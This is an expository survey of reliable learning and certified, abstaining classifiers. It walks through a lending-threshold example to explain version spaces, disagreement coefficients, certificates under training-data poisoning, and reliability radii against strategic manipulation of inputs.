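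They call a learner reliable if its program answers "yes" only for positive cases and "no" only for negative ones. Since a program that always abstains would qualify, they also require the learner to be useful, meaning that with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, its program answers "I don't know" for at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population. An unlucky sample can make a reliable learner abstain often, but any "yes" or "no" it gives is still correct.

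El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the same requirement, which they call perfect learning, in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Their selective classifier pairs a function $f$, which assigns a label, with a function $g$, which is 1 if the learner issues that label and 0 if it abstains. Coverage is the average of $g$, and risk is the error rate among the cases where $g=1$. A perfect selective classifier has zero risk with certainty, whatever the population and whichever rule in the hypothesis class is true.

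### From records to certified scores

The lender starts with every threshold rule. When a borrower who scored 40 defaults, the lender eliminates all thresholds of 40 or less, since those rules would have accepted that borrower. When a borrower who scored 80 repays, the lender eliminates all thresholds above 80. The lender can then certify refusals for scores up to 40 and acceptances for scores of 80 or more. Each further record either shrinks the version space or leaves it unchanged, and at the end only the thresholds from 59 to 62 remain. The records of the defaulter at 58 and the repayer at 62 would have been enough to produce the same result.

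In symbols, if $H$ is the hypothesis class and $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_m,y_m)$ are the records, the version space and its agreement region are

$$V=\{h\in H : h(x_i)=y_i \text{ for all } i\},\qquad \mathrm{Agree}(V)=\{x : h(x)=h'(x)\text{ for all }h,h'\in V\}.$$

The learner certifies the common label inside the agreement region and abstains everywhere else.

| Score | Threshold 59 | Threshold 60 | Threshold 61 | Threshold 62 | Decision |
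|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 or less | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | certified refusal |
| 59 | accept | refuse | refuse | refuse | abstain |
| 60 | accept | accept | refuse | refuse | abstain |
| 61 | accept | accept | accept | refuse | abstain |
| 62 or more | accept | accept | accept | accept | certified acceptance |

The true rule is in the hypothesis class and labels every record correctly, so it is in the version space. If all the rules in the version space give an applicant the same label, the true rule gives that label too, so the certified decision is correct.

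This proof needs realizability, accurate records and original scores, but unlike a PAC guarantee it still holds if the population changes. If next year's applicants come from a poorer town, fewer of them may get a certificate, but every certificate remains correct as long as the same threshold separates repayers from defaulters.

No reliable learner can certify a label outside the agreement region. Suppose a learner certifies "accept" for a score of 60. Thresholds 60 and 61 both fit the records, but only 60 accepts this score. The learner sees the same records whichever threshold is true, so it would wrongly certify "accept" if the true threshold were 61. The same argument applies to any label at any point outside the agreement region. El-Yaniv and Wiener complete the proof by constructing a population from the recorded cases and the disputed one. The learner then has a positive probability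 of drawing exactly these records and later making the error on the disputed case. No algorithm can therefore reliably certify a decision for the applicant at 60 unless the lender has more records or uses a smaller hypothesis class.

The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing the version space, which may be infinite. It adds the new applicant to the records with the label "repaid", checks whether some rule fits them all, and then does the same with "defaulted". If a rule fits in both cases, the learner abstains. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that for linear rules, this takes two standard tests of whether a line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate two sets of points.

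### How much the learner can certify

For threshold rules, we can bound the abstention rate by treating the new applicant and the $m$ records as $m+1$ people drawn at random, with one set aside as the applicant. If no two people have the same score, the learner abstains only if the applicant is the highest-scoring defaulter or the lowest-scoring repayer in the whole group. The chance of this is at most $2/(m+1)$, or about 0.2% with a thousand records.

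The general tool is the disagreement coefficient, which Steve Hanneke introduced in 2007. Let $B(h^*,r)$ be the set of rules that differ from the true rule $h^*$ on at most a share $r$ of the population, and let $\mathrm{DIS}$ stand for the region where the rules in a set do not all agree. The coefficient is

$$\theta=\sup_{r>r_0}\frac{\Pr\bigl[x\in \mathrm{DIS}(B(h^*,r))\bigr]}{r},$$

where $r_0$ is the smallest error rate of interest. By ordinary PAC theory, every rule that fits $m$ random records probably has an error rate below some small $r$, which shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$. All the surviving rules are then in $B(h^*,r)$, so the learner abstains on at most a share $\theta r$ of the population. Individually accurate rules can still disagree about many people if each makes its few errors in a different place, and $\theta$ measures how far this can go.

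*Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) explains that the coefficient is 2 for thresholds, because a rule with error $r$ can place its threshold too high or too low, and the disputed region grows by $r$ on each side. The coefficient can be much larger for rules that accept an interval of scores. Suppose the true rule accepts only a narrow band that contains 1% of applicants. A rule that accepts a different, tiny band anywhere else is wrong about just over 1% of applicants, but such rules together put every applicant in dispute, so the coefficient is about 100. If all surviving rules have an error rate of at most 0.1%, the guaranteed coverage is 99.8% for thresholds but only 90% for the narrow band.

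The coefficient depends on the population and the true rule, which the learner doesn't know. Its largest possible value, the star number, depends only on the hypothesis class. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) defines the star number as the largest number of points for which the class contains a central rule and, for each point, another rule that differs from the central one at that point and at none of the others. For thresholds it is 2. For example, a threshold of 61 refuses 60 and accepts 61. Lowering it to 60 changes only the decision on 60, and raising it to 62 changes only the decision on 61.

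According to Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, the star number $s$ determines the price of never being wrong. After $n$ records, the best abstention rate that any reliable learner can guarantee on average lies between

$$\frac{\min\{s,n+1\}}{2e\,(n+1)}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\min\{s,n+1\}}{n+1}.$$

In ordinary learning the VC dimension plays this role, and it can be far smaller than the star number $s$. Suppose there are $N$ kinds of applicant, with one rule for each kind that accepts only that kind and one more rule that accepts nobody. The VC dimension is 1, but the star number is $N$, because a default by one kind of applicant eliminates only one rule. If $s$ is infinite, the lower limit stays at $1/(2e)$, about 18%, however many records there are.

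Linear rules with two or more features have an infinite star number, and El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that a reliable learner for them can even have zero coverage at every sample size. In their example, ordinary learning would be easy. The population lies on two arcs that bulge towards each other, with positive cases on one and negative cases on the other. The region where all lines that fit the data agree is a pair of polygons with their corners at recorded points, and new cases on the arcs always fall just outside it.

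Real populations are unlikely to look like this. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage approaches 100% as records accumulate if the population is a mixture of finitely many Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters. But a lender that scores people on several features cannot assume good coverage without knowing something about how those features are distributed.

It can also choose its next records well. In the running example, another thousand borrowers with scores above 70 would rule out no thresholds, while one borrower at 60 who repays would rule out both 61 and 62. This is the idea of active learning, where the learner requests only the labels it cannot already deduce. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, show that when reliable learning has good coverage, active learning needs fewer labels.

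### Confidence scores and promises of stability

A common way to abstain is to withhold decisions whose confidence is below some level. El-Yaniv and Wiener note that the best selection function does not have this form. Confidence usually reflects how far a case lies from the boundary of one fitted rule, while a certificate depends on all the rules that fit the data. Suppose a lender uses income and savings and separates repayers from defaulters with a line. An applicant with a huge income and no savings, unlike anyone in the records, may be far from the line and get a confidence of 99%. But a slightly different line may fit the records equally well and place this applicant among the defaulters, so a reliable learner must abstain. An applicant close to the line may have a low confidence and still get a certificate if repayers surround them.

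Jiang also studies learners that are allowed to make mistakes but are penalized for them. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-t/(1-t)$, so in expectation, answering is at least as good as abstaining only if the label is correct with probability at least $t$. At $t=0.9$, a wrong answer loses nine points. The requirement of reliable learning is the limit as $t$ approaches 1, and no finite penalty is equivalent to it. Conformal prediction also gives only a probabilistic guarantee, since it controls how often a set of candidate labels misses the true one.

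Certified robustness, which is easier to mistake for certified correctness, guarantees only that a prediction would stay the same if someone altered the input or the training data within stated limits. One method splits the training data into parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. If 100 classifiers vote 80 to 20 and each false record can affect only one of them, an attacker with fewer than 30 false records cannot reverse the result. All 80 could still be wrong, so the guarantee is of little use to an applicant who contests a refusal. As Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) point out in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, a classifier that refuses everyone, whatever the data, satisfies any guarantee of this kind.

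### When some training records are false

Balcan and colleagues extend reliable learning to training data that an adversary has partly corrupted. The adversary may know in advance which applicant the lender will judge and choose every false record to influence that one decision. For each applicant $x$, the learner outputs a label $y$ and a level $\eta$. The label must be correct if the true rule is in the hypothesis class and the adversary has changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the records. A negative $\eta$ means the learner abstains.

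Where a reliable learner keeps only the rules that fit every record, this one also keeps rules that make a few mistakes. If $S'$ is the data it receives, it works with

$$H_\eta(S')=\{h\in H : h \text{ errs on at most a share } \eta \text{ of } S'\}$$

and certifies the labels on which all of these rules agree. The true rule errs only on false records, so if there are few enough of them it belongs to this set, and the earlier proof goes through as before.

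Suppose the lender has ten borrowers at each score from 40 to 80, except for the empty gap from 59 to 61, and fears that up to 15 records are false. A threshold of 58 misclassifies the ten defaulters at 58, and a threshold of 63 misclassifies the ten repayers at 62, so both are possible again. Thresholds further out misclassify at least 20 records and are ruled out. The lender can now certify acceptance only from 63 and refusal only up to 57. Certificates of acceptance get stronger as the score rises. A rule that refuses someone at 70 needs a threshold of at least 71, which misclassifies all 90 repayers from 62 to 70, so the certificate at 70 holds unless at least 90 records are false.

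The learner can find this number for each applicant by retraining twice, once with each label forced on the applicant, and counting the best rule's errors each time. For linear rules this can be very slow. Balcan and colleagues give a fast method for the case where the adversary can replace only randomly chosen records and the features follow a log-concave distribution.

An adversary within the budget cannot make a certificate false but can make the learner abstain. The applicants protected from forced abstention are those on whom all rules within a distance $2\eta$ of the true rule agree, where distance is the share of the original records on which two rules differ. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can protect more applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 records, the adversary may change ten, and another rule differs from the true one on 20 records and on the new applicant. The adversary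 can relabel ten of the 20 to match the other rule, so that each rule errs on ten records. If the other rule were true, an adversary with the same budget could have produced the same data, so a learner that certifies either label would be wrong in one of the two cases.

The disagreement coefficient also determines how much poisoning reduces coverage. For linear boundaries through the centre of a uniformly filled ball in $d$ dimensions, the coefficient is at most $\pi\sqrt d$. Balcan and colleagues calculate that with nine features, 1% of the data poisoned and a large sample, the learner can still certify more than 80% of cases. The same formula guarantees only 34% coverage with 100 features, and none with a few hundred.

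### Flexible hypothesis classes

All these certificates assume that the true rule is in the hypothesis class. A larger class makes this assumption more plausible, but it also leaves more rules that fit the data and can disagree. Suppose the lender allows every possible function of the score. For any score not in its records, one function that fits the records accepts the applicant and another refuses. The lender can therefore certify decisions only for scores it has already seen. The same problem arises with any model that can fit the records together with either label for a new applicant, as large neural networks often can.

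Blum and Saless (2025), in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks*, get around this with a complexity measure that scores how unnatural each rule is. The user sets $b$, the number of false records to allow for. For each case, the learner outputs a label $y$ and two complexity levels, $c_{\text{low}}$ and $c_{\text{high}}$. Some rule of complexity $c_{\text{low}}$ makes at most $b$ errors on the data and gives the case the label $y$. Every rule that makes at most $b$ errors and gives the case a different label has complexity at least $c_{\text{high}}$. If at most $b$ records are false and the true rule has complexity below $c_{\text{high}}$, the label $y$ is correct. The learner abstains if $c_{\text{high}}$ is no larger than $c_{\text{low}}$.

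One of their measures counts how often a rule switches between refusing and accepting as the score rises. Suppose all the lender's records are accurate and include people at 69 and 71 but nobody at 70. A rule with a single switch, somewhere from 59 to 62, fits the records and accepts an applicant at 70. A rule that refuses that applicant needs three switches, first to accepting, then back to refusing, then to accepting again. The learner therefore outputs "accept" with levels 1 and 3, and accepting is correct if the true rule switches fewer than three times. At 60, one switch is enough for either label, so the learner abstains. If nobody in the records scored above 95, a rule can refuse an applicant at 97 with only two switches. The certificate for that applicant therefore requires the true rule to switch fewer than two times, which is a stronger assumption than the one needed at 70.

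Another measure treats a rule as more complex the closer the applicant is to someone the rule would treat differently. If the records are accurate, an acceptance is then correct when the true rule gives the same label to everyone no farther from the applicant than the nearest recorded repayer. This works for any rule and any number of features, provided there is a meaningful distance between people.

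Blum and Saless prove that their learner certifies as many cases as possible at every level of complexity. If the true rule switches $c$ times, about $(b+1)c/\varepsilon$ clean records (up to logarithmic factors) are enough to cover a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the population, as long as enough people lie on each side of every switch. The records then include at least $b+1$ people close to each switch on each side, so a rule with at most $b$ errors must switch in nearly the same places. For a complexity measure based on the distance between the boundary and all the data, finding the best certificate is NP-hard with three or more labels, though not with two.

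The data cannot confirm that the true rule is simple, so the guarantee still rests on an assumption, though in a different form. But the learner does not have to fix one hypothesis class for everyone, and each applicant can see how simple the true rule must be for the decision about them to be right. The label can also depend on how many false records the user allows. In a worked example by Blum and Saless, a test point is labeled positive when the user allows only a few false records and negative once the user allows seven, because the allowance then permits a rule that labels everything negative.

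### When no rule fits the data

In real credit data, every threshold usually errs on some records, so the data are not realizable and the version space is empty. Balcan and colleagues replace it with the set of all rules whose error rate on the uncorrupted data is at most $\nu$, a tolerance the user must supply. The learner issues a label only if all these rules agree on it. To allow for poisoning, it checks for agreement among all rules with an error rate of at most $\eta+\nu$ on the data it received.

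The guarantee is then that every low-error rule in the class gives the applicant this label. Suppose the best threshold errs on 8% of borrowers, and all thresholds with an error rate of at most 9% lie between 55 and 66. The lender can truthfully tell an applicant who scores 70 that each of those rules accepts them. If one in twenty people who score 70 will default, those people get the same assurance, and every low-error rule is wrong about them. A higher error tolerance admits more rules and reduces coverage, while a tolerance below the best rule's error rate leaves no rules to compare.

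Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011), in *Agnostic Selective Classification*, similarly aim to give the same label as the best rule in the class whenever the learner does not abstain. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2019), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification, Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, call such a classifier pointwise-competitive. Under a condition on the noise, Wiener and El-Yaniv show that the share of abstentions shrinks to zero as data accumulate, at a rate that again depends on the disagreement coefficient. Their method has to find the rule with the fewest errors on noisy data, which is computationally hard in general, so in practice they approximate it.

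An applicant who suspects that another equally accurate threshold would have accepted him can learn from this agreement that none would, but the refusal may still be wrong. If he would repay even though every low-error rule refuses him, he is an exception of the kind that Cen and Raghavan describe, and the learner will still refuse him with its full guarantee.

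## Certificates for inputs that someone has moved

All of these certificates concern the score that the lender sees. Every rule that fits the lender's records accepts a score of 62, but the certificate for that score is wrong about an applicant who started at 57. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem, assuming that the training records are accurate but that an opponent who knows the published rule can change the new input. For each input it receives, the learner gives a label and a distance, and the label is certain to be correct if the input has moved by less than that distance.

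### Four meanings of a correct answer

If someone moves from $x$ to $z$, the true label of $z$ may differ from that of $x$, so "correct" needs a definition. Balcan and colleagues use four definitions, three from research on attacks against classifiers and one inspired by Zhang and Conitzer's work on incentives. In the table, $f$ is the published rule, $h^*$ is the true rule, and 1 is the label that people want.

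| Loss | The decision on report $z$ is an error if |
|---|---|
| Constrained adversary | $f(z)\neq h^*(z)$ and $h^*(z)=h^*(x)$ |
| True label | $f(z)\neq h^*(z)$ |
| Stability | $f(z)\neq h^*(x)$ |
| Incentive-aware | $f(z)\neq h^*(x)$, and either $h^*(x)=0$ or $z=x$ |

The loss for a person who starts at $x$ is 1 if any report within their reach $R(x)$ leads to an error, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose software reads handwritten cheques, each for either 1 or 7 euros. If someone smudges a 1 but it is still clearly legible, the constrained-adversary loss requires the software to read a 1. This loss ignores any alteration that turns the 1 into a 7. The true-label loss also covers those alterations, and requires the software to read what is on the paper now, which is a 7. Under the stability loss, the software must return the amount the account holder wrote, however convincing the new 7 looks. The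 incentive-aware loss also requires the original amount, but under the assumption that only people with a cheque for 1 ever alter it.

In the lending example, suppose the true threshold is 60 and an applicant raises their score from 57 to 62. Under the true-label loss, the correct answer is to accept, which suits a lender who believes the improvement is real. Under the stability and incentive-aware losses, the correct answer is to refuse, because both treat the change as gaming. The constrained-adversary loss ignores the move.

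The first three losses are equivalent if nobody can cross the true boundary. Image recognition researchers often assume this, reasoning that a change too small to see cannot turn a cat into a dog. The lender cannot assume it, because with a threshold of 60 everyone from 55 to 64 can cross.

A learner can compute the stability and incentive-aware losses on its training data by comparing decisions with the recorded labels. To compute the other two losses, it would need the true label of every report that someone could have made, including reports unlike anything in the data.

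### The largest region that a learner can certify

The learner attaches a number $r(z)$, the reliability radius, to each report $z$. If $r(z)=-1$, the learner abstains. If $r(z)=0$, it guarantees only that the label is right for the report as it stands. If $r(z)>0$, it guarantees zero loss for every original $x$ at a distance less than $r(z)$ from $z$. The inequality is strict, so on the lender's whole-point scale, a radius of 6 covers moves of up to 5 points.

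The learner doesn't require an estimate of how far people can move. It outputs the radius, and a lender, an auditor or the applicant can compare that with their own estimate.

Theorem 3.1 of Balcan and colleagues gives the largest region that any learner can certify at each radius. For the constrained-adversary and true-label losses, this is the agreement region of the version space $V$. A correct label for the report $z$ avoids both kinds of error wherever $z$ came from, so the radius is infinite. Outside the region the learner must abstain, because $z$ may be the original input.

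The stability loss is more demanding, because the label has to be right for every point from which someone could have come. The largest region at radius $r$ is

$$A_{ST}(r)=\{z : h(x)=h'(z)\ \text{for all } h,h'\in V \text{ and all } x \text{ with } d(x,z)<r\}.$$

The whole ball around the report must lie in the agreement region, and every point in the ball must have the same label as the report. Together, these conditions are sufficient because the true rule is in $V$. They are also necessary. Suppose the lender sees a 66 and wants to allow for moves of 5 points. The applicant may have started at 61, which a threshold of 61 accepts and a threshold of 62 refuses. Either label the lender certifies would be wrong under one of these thresholds.

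The second condition would matter if the records left only one possible threshold, 62. No scores would be disputed, so any ball would lie in the agreement region. But a report of 64 could still have come from 61, so the learner has to check the labels as well. For linear rules on continuous features, Balcan and colleagues prove that this check is unnecessary as long as no training point lies exactly on the true boundary. The true rule can then always be tilted slightly without misclassifying any record, which leaves a thin disputed strip along the boundary that a ball without disputed points cannot cross.

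A certified region for the incentive-aware loss has different requirements for the two labels:

$$A_{IA}(r)=\{z : \text{every } h\in V \text{ accepts every } x \text{ with } d(x,z)<r\}\ \cup\ \{z : \text{every } h\in V \text{ refuses } z\}.$$

For a refusal, the surviving rules only need to agree on the report itself. Suppose they all refuse $z$, so the true label of $z$ is 0. If the applicant had started at some $x$ with true label 1, they would not have moved, by assumption, so $x$ and $z$ would be the same point with two different labels, which is impossible. The applicant's true label is therefore 0, and the refusal is correct. This holds for any distance between $x$ and $z$, so the radius is infinite.

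This does not help certify an acceptance, because people with true label 0 may move anywhere within reach. The learner must show that none of them could have produced the report, which it can do only if every surviving rule accepts every point in the ball. This is the same condition as for stability.

### Reach that is not a ball

Balcan and colleagues extend the theorem to reaches of any shape, including the manipulation graphs described earlier. Instead of a ball, the learner considers the set of all originals from which someone could have reached $z$,

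$$R^{-1}(z)=\{x : z\in R(x)\},$$

and it certifies or abstains without giving a radius. The conditions for each loss stay the same, with $R^{-1}(z)$ in place of the ball, and again no learner can certify more.

The lender also needs to check that every score an applicant could have started from gets the same label. If an agency sells a fix worth exactly ten points, someone who shows a 68 started at either 58 or 68. The lender's surviving thresholds agree on each score, but they all refuse 58 and accept 68, so the lender cannot certify the acceptance.

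Whether a decision can be certified also depends on the direction in which people can move their inputs. In Zhang and Conitzer's example, a non-profit wants to serve people with low savings, and its customers can hide savings but not invent them. A customer who shows a large balance has at least that much, so the non-profit can certify a refusal under the stability loss without assuming anything about motives. It can never certify an acceptance, because someone who shows a small balance may be hiding any amount.

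### What the lender can certify

The surviving thresholds run from 59 to 62, and people can move by up to 5 points in either direction. Under the stability loss, the radius of an acceptance is its distance to the nearest score that is not a certain acceptance. Here that score is 61. A report of 62 has a radius of 1, so its acceptance is certain only if the applicant has not moved. A report of 66 has a radius of 5, which is too small because the applicant could have moved up from 61. A report of 67 has a radius of 6, which is more than anyone can move, so the lender can certify acceptance from 67 up. For refusals, the nearest score that is not a certain refusal is 59, so the highest score at which the lender can certify refusal is 53.

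The incentive-aware certificate also starts accepting at 67, but it certifies refusals up to 58, including those from 54 to 58 that the stability certificate does not certify. The learner abstains between 59 and 66.

### How many people keep a certificate

The size of a certified region can be misleading, because the region consists of reports, some of which people may rarely make. Balcan and colleagues therefore also measure the safely-reliable region, which consists of original features. A person at $x$ belongs to it at levels $r_1$ and $r_2$ if every report within distance $r_1$ of $x$ has a reliability radius of at least $r_2$. Such a person gets a certificate of at least that radius whichever of those reports they make. Under the incentive-aware loss, people with true label 1 do not move, so only their original features need a reliability radius of at least $r_2$.

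For the lender, the table allows for moves of 5 points and requires certificates that cover moves of 5 points.

| Loss | Reports with a certified refusal | Reports with a certified acceptance | Original scores in the safely-reliable region |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | 58 or less | 62 or more | 53 or less, 67 or more |
| Stability | 53 or less | 67 or more | 48 or less, 72 or more |
| Incentive-aware | 58 or less | 67 or more | 53 or less, 67 or more |

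The stability loss leaves out 23 original scores, and the other two losses leave out 13 each. Under all three, the scores left out include the three disputed ones, 59 to 61. The rest are left out because of reach: 20 under the stability loss and 10 under each of the others.

Theorem 3.3 has the same structure for linear rules on $d$ features. It assumes that the boundary passes through the population's mean and the features follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. Isotropic means that the features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, and the log-concave family includes the normal distribution. With a sample of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ and probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of the population in the safely-reliable region is at least the bound in the second column minus a remainder of order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ (up to logarithmic factors).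 The last two columns give an example with $r_1=r_2=0.1$ and enough data for the remainder to vanish.

| Loss | Bound, before the remainder | Guaranteed share | Actual share for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | $1-2r_1$ | 80% | 92% |
| Stability | $1-2(r_1+r_2)$ | 60% | 84% |
| Incentive-aware | $1-(r_1+r_2)$ | 80% | 92% |

The constrained-adversary loss has the same safely-reliable region as the true-label loss, except in cases of probability zero.

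The sample is large enough that every rule that fits the data probably has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In a log-concave population, two linear rules that rarely disagree must have nearly the same direction. They can then differ only close to the boundary or very far from the centre, where there are few people. The rules therefore agree on everyone outside a strip around the boundary whose width is of order $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, apart from the few people far from the centre. To keep a whole ball of radius $r$ inside the agreement region, the proof widens the strip by $r$ on each side. The density of an isotropic log-concave distribution in any one direction is at most 1, so the wider strip excludes at most an extra $2r$ of the population. For stability, the proof adds the two radii. For the incentive-aware loss, it removes a strip of width $r_2$ on the side of people with true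 label 1 and one of width $r_1$ on the side of people with true label 0.

These bounds are useful only if people can't move their inputs far. If the lender's five points were a quarter of a standard deviation, the guaranteed share would be 50% for the incentive-aware loss and zero for stability. In a normal population the actual shares would be about 80% and 62%, so the bounds considerably understate coverage. With $d$ features, $\varepsilon$ must be small compared with $1/\sqrt d$ to keep the remainder small, so the required sample grows at least in proportion to $d^2$.

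Balcan and colleagues prove similar bounds for curved boundaries, if the population is spread fairly evenly and the boundary is smooth enough. The term for the true-label loss is then $2b(C+1)r_1$ instead of $2r_1$, where $b$ is the highest population density and $C$ limits how steep the boundary can be. When the boundary is steep, a short move can cross it from farther away, as measured along one feature, so more people are close enough to cross. The boundary must be smoother when there are more features, so this condition is hard to meet for a lender that uses many.

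Coverage also depends on who applies. If new applicants come from a population $Q$ different from the training population $P$, the certificates stay correct, but the disagreement coefficient must be calculated using the disputed region's share of $Q$. In one of the paper's examples, the training scores are uniform between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$, the threshold is 0, and the coefficient is 2. If the new scores are uniform between $-1$ and $1$, the coefficient falls to 1 because a smaller share of applicants is near the threshold. By the same calculation, it would rise to 4 if the new scores were uniform between $-\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac14$.

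### Computing the radius

For one score, the lender can find the radius by counting. With several features and linear rules, the learner has to search for the nearest point about which two surviving rules disagree. If $w$ and $w'$ are the weights of the two rules and the labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$, the problem is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{w,w',z'}\ \|z-z'\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad & y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle\ge 0,\ \ y_i\langle w',x_i\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every record } i,\\ & \langle w,z'\rangle\langle w',z'\rangle\le 0,\quad \|w\|=\|w'\|=1.\end{aligned}$$

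The first line requires both rules to fit all the records, and the second requires them to disagree at $z'$ (or $z'$ to lie on one of the boundaries). The radius is the square root of the minimum. The same approach works for any hypothesis class in which a straight line between two points with different true labels always passes through the region where rules that fit the records disagree. Linear rules and rules with smooth boundaries have this property. Under the incentive-aware loss, the learner needs this search only for acceptances. For a refusal, it only has to check whether some rule that fits the records would accept the report.

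Balcan and colleagues suggest general-purpose numerical solvers for the search. However, a solver can get stuck at a disputed point that is not the nearest one and return a radius that is too large. Even a slightly suboptimal solution can therefore produce a false certificate.

They also propose a version without hard constraints. It looks for two rules and a point $z'$ such that one rule fits the records and refuses $z'$ while the other fits the records and accepts it, and it adds a penalty for every error:

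$$\min_{h,h',z'}\ \|z-z'\|^2+\lambda\bigl[\hat R(h,S\cup\{(z',0)\})+\hat R(h',S\cup\{(z',1)\})\bigr].$$

Here $\hat R$ is the error on the given data and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The nearest disputed point has no penalty, so the minimum is at most the square of the true radius. The distance from $z$ to the point this search finds is therefore at most the true radius, which makes the certificate cautious. This too holds only if the solver finds the exact minimum.

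A third method avoids the search by using a single fitted rule. It certifies a report that is far enough from the rule's boundary and close enough to the centre of the population, using distance thresholds from the proof of Theorem 3.3. This is much faster, but the guarantee holds only with high probability and only if the population is log-concave.

Neural networks make this harder, and Balcan and colleagues list an efficient implementation for them as an open question. The search would have to train two networks for every applicant while also moving the disputed point, and usually no one can tell whether training has reached the best solution. Even a perfect search might find a disputed point right next to the report, because networks are flexible enough to fit it. Blum and Saless describe both difficulties in *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learning*, an abstract about their certificates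 against false training records. They address the flexibility with a complexity measure, and they avoid retraining for every case by using algorithms that update an earlier solution, based on dynamic programming and matching problems. These algorithms are faster in several settings, but they don't train neural networks.

### The assumption that qualified people never move

The certified refusals from 54 to 58 depend on the assumption that people with true label 1 have no reason to move. Balcan and colleagues give the example of loan approval, where an applicant who deserves the loan has nothing to gain from changing anything. But the lender does not see the true label and decides by its published rule. If the true threshold is 59 and the lender accepts at 62, applicants at 59 to 61 would repay but be refused, so they have as much reason to move as anyone else.

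In the standard game, these people do move, because their best response depends on the published rule and the cost of moving, not on their true label. Sharma and Sun, in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025), describe the field's first models as games in which "negatively classified agents" change their features. Agents behave the same way in *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) and *When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025).

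The premise would be true of rational applicants if the published rule accepted every qualified person without their having to move. A cut-off of 59 would accept them all for every threshold that the lender's data allow, but it would also let in unqualified people from 54 to 58. If a cautious lender lends only when it can certify the acceptance, its cut-off is effectively 67, and everyone from 62 to 66 is qualified but has a reason to move.

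The premise also changes which rules score well. In Zhang and Conitzer's example with three sets of features, the best rule accepts only $x_3$, and it works because only the qualified people can move there. The incentive-aware loss, which their work inspired, assumes that those people stay at $x_2$, so the same rule gets half the population wrong.

A certificate can be correct even when its premise is false. The lender's certified acceptances are still correct, because the ball around the report covers everyone who could have moved there, qualified or not. A certified refusal would be wrong only if a qualified person ended up at 58 or below, and no one who wants a loan would move to a score that the lender refuses.

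The lender can drop the premise. Suppose it assumes that people may raise their scores by up to 5 points but never lower them. Someone who shows a score $z$ then started between $z-5$ and $z$. If $z$ is 58 or less, every possible original score is a certain refusal, and if $z$ is 67 or more, every possible original score is a certain acceptance. By the general version of the theorem, the lender can certify both under the stability loss. These are the same certificates as before, and the assumption about the direction of moves still holds when qualified people respond to the rule.

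Both assumptions fail for people who misjudge the rule. Suppose an applicant with a score of 63 closes two old credit cards, believing this will help, and her score drops to 58. She would repay, but the incentive-aware certificate certifies her refusal as correct with an infinite radius. The stability radius at 58 is only 1, so she or anyone reviewing the decision could have seen from it that a one-point shift could make the refusal wrong. A lender that relies on the incentive-aware certificate would therefore do well to report the stability radius too.

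The incentive-aware loss is conservative about acceptances because it allows for unqualified people moving anywhere within reach, even if they gain nothing by it. A rational applicant facing a cut-off of 62 would not raise their score to 64, but the learner still abstains at 64 in case an unqualified applicant did.

### What is proved for strategic behaviour

Balcan and Sharma returned to the subject in *Learning reliably under adversarial attacks, distribution shifts and strategic agents*, written for the 2025 NeurIPS workshop *Reliable ML from Unreliable Data*. Their motivating example is generative AI, which lets malicious agents produce many fake online reviews with little effort. According to the abstract, work that followed the certificates against poisoned data has shown how to give similar guarantees for test-time attacks, distribution shifts and "strategic manipulations".

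The abstract does not specify a theorem for the strategic case, but the incentive-aware part of Theorem 3.1 fits the description best. Sharma lists two other papers about people who respond to a classifier, the one with Sun and *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), but both are about improvement. In the latter, Attias, Blum and colleagues call it an open question whether learning with improvements has a similar connection to reliable learning under attack. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) still describes the question as open.

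If they mean the incentive-aware result, the proved guarantee is narrower than "strategic manipulations" suggests. It requires accurate records and a true rule in the hypothesis class. Balcan and colleagues also have a version for noisy data, which certifies the label that all low-error rules give, but they state it only for the constrained-adversary loss. In the incentive-aware theorem, whether a person may move depends on their true label and not on the published rule, although in the lender's case the rule gives people their reason to move.

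## What a certificate needs when agents respond rationally

The incentive-aware certificate assumes that qualified people never move. But rational agents, qualified or not, move whenever the published rule makes moving worthwhile. If the learner assumes that agents are rational, it can predict what they will report, which leaves fewer of the lender's applicants without a certified decision.

The derivation assumes that every change is gaming, that the learner knows how far agents can move, that the training records contain people's original features, that some rule in the hypothesis class is right about everyone, and that agents benefit only from being accepted. The learner publishes a set $P$ of reports that it accepts. It refuses some of the other reports and abstains on the rest, deferring them to a human. Deferral is worth nothing to the agent, as in *When In Doubt, Abstain*, and every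 move has a cost, however small.

### Reports that nobody moves to

Agents change their features only to get accepted, so nobody changes them to a report that would be refused or deferred. Anyone who submits such a report is therefore showing their original features.

*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* uses this fact to choose training data. Its algorithm obtains true labels only for people the current rule refuses, since their features are sure to be unaltered. It can ignore the people it accepts because the paper assumes that the population is symmetric around the centre and that the true boundary passes through it. Each ignored case therefore has a mirror image on the other side that provides the same information.

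The learner can therefore certify a refusal at every report outside $P$ that all rules in the version space refuse. The incentive-aware certificate covers the same refusals, but it relies on qualified people having no reason to move. Here the learner only needs to assume that nobody spends effort on getting refused.

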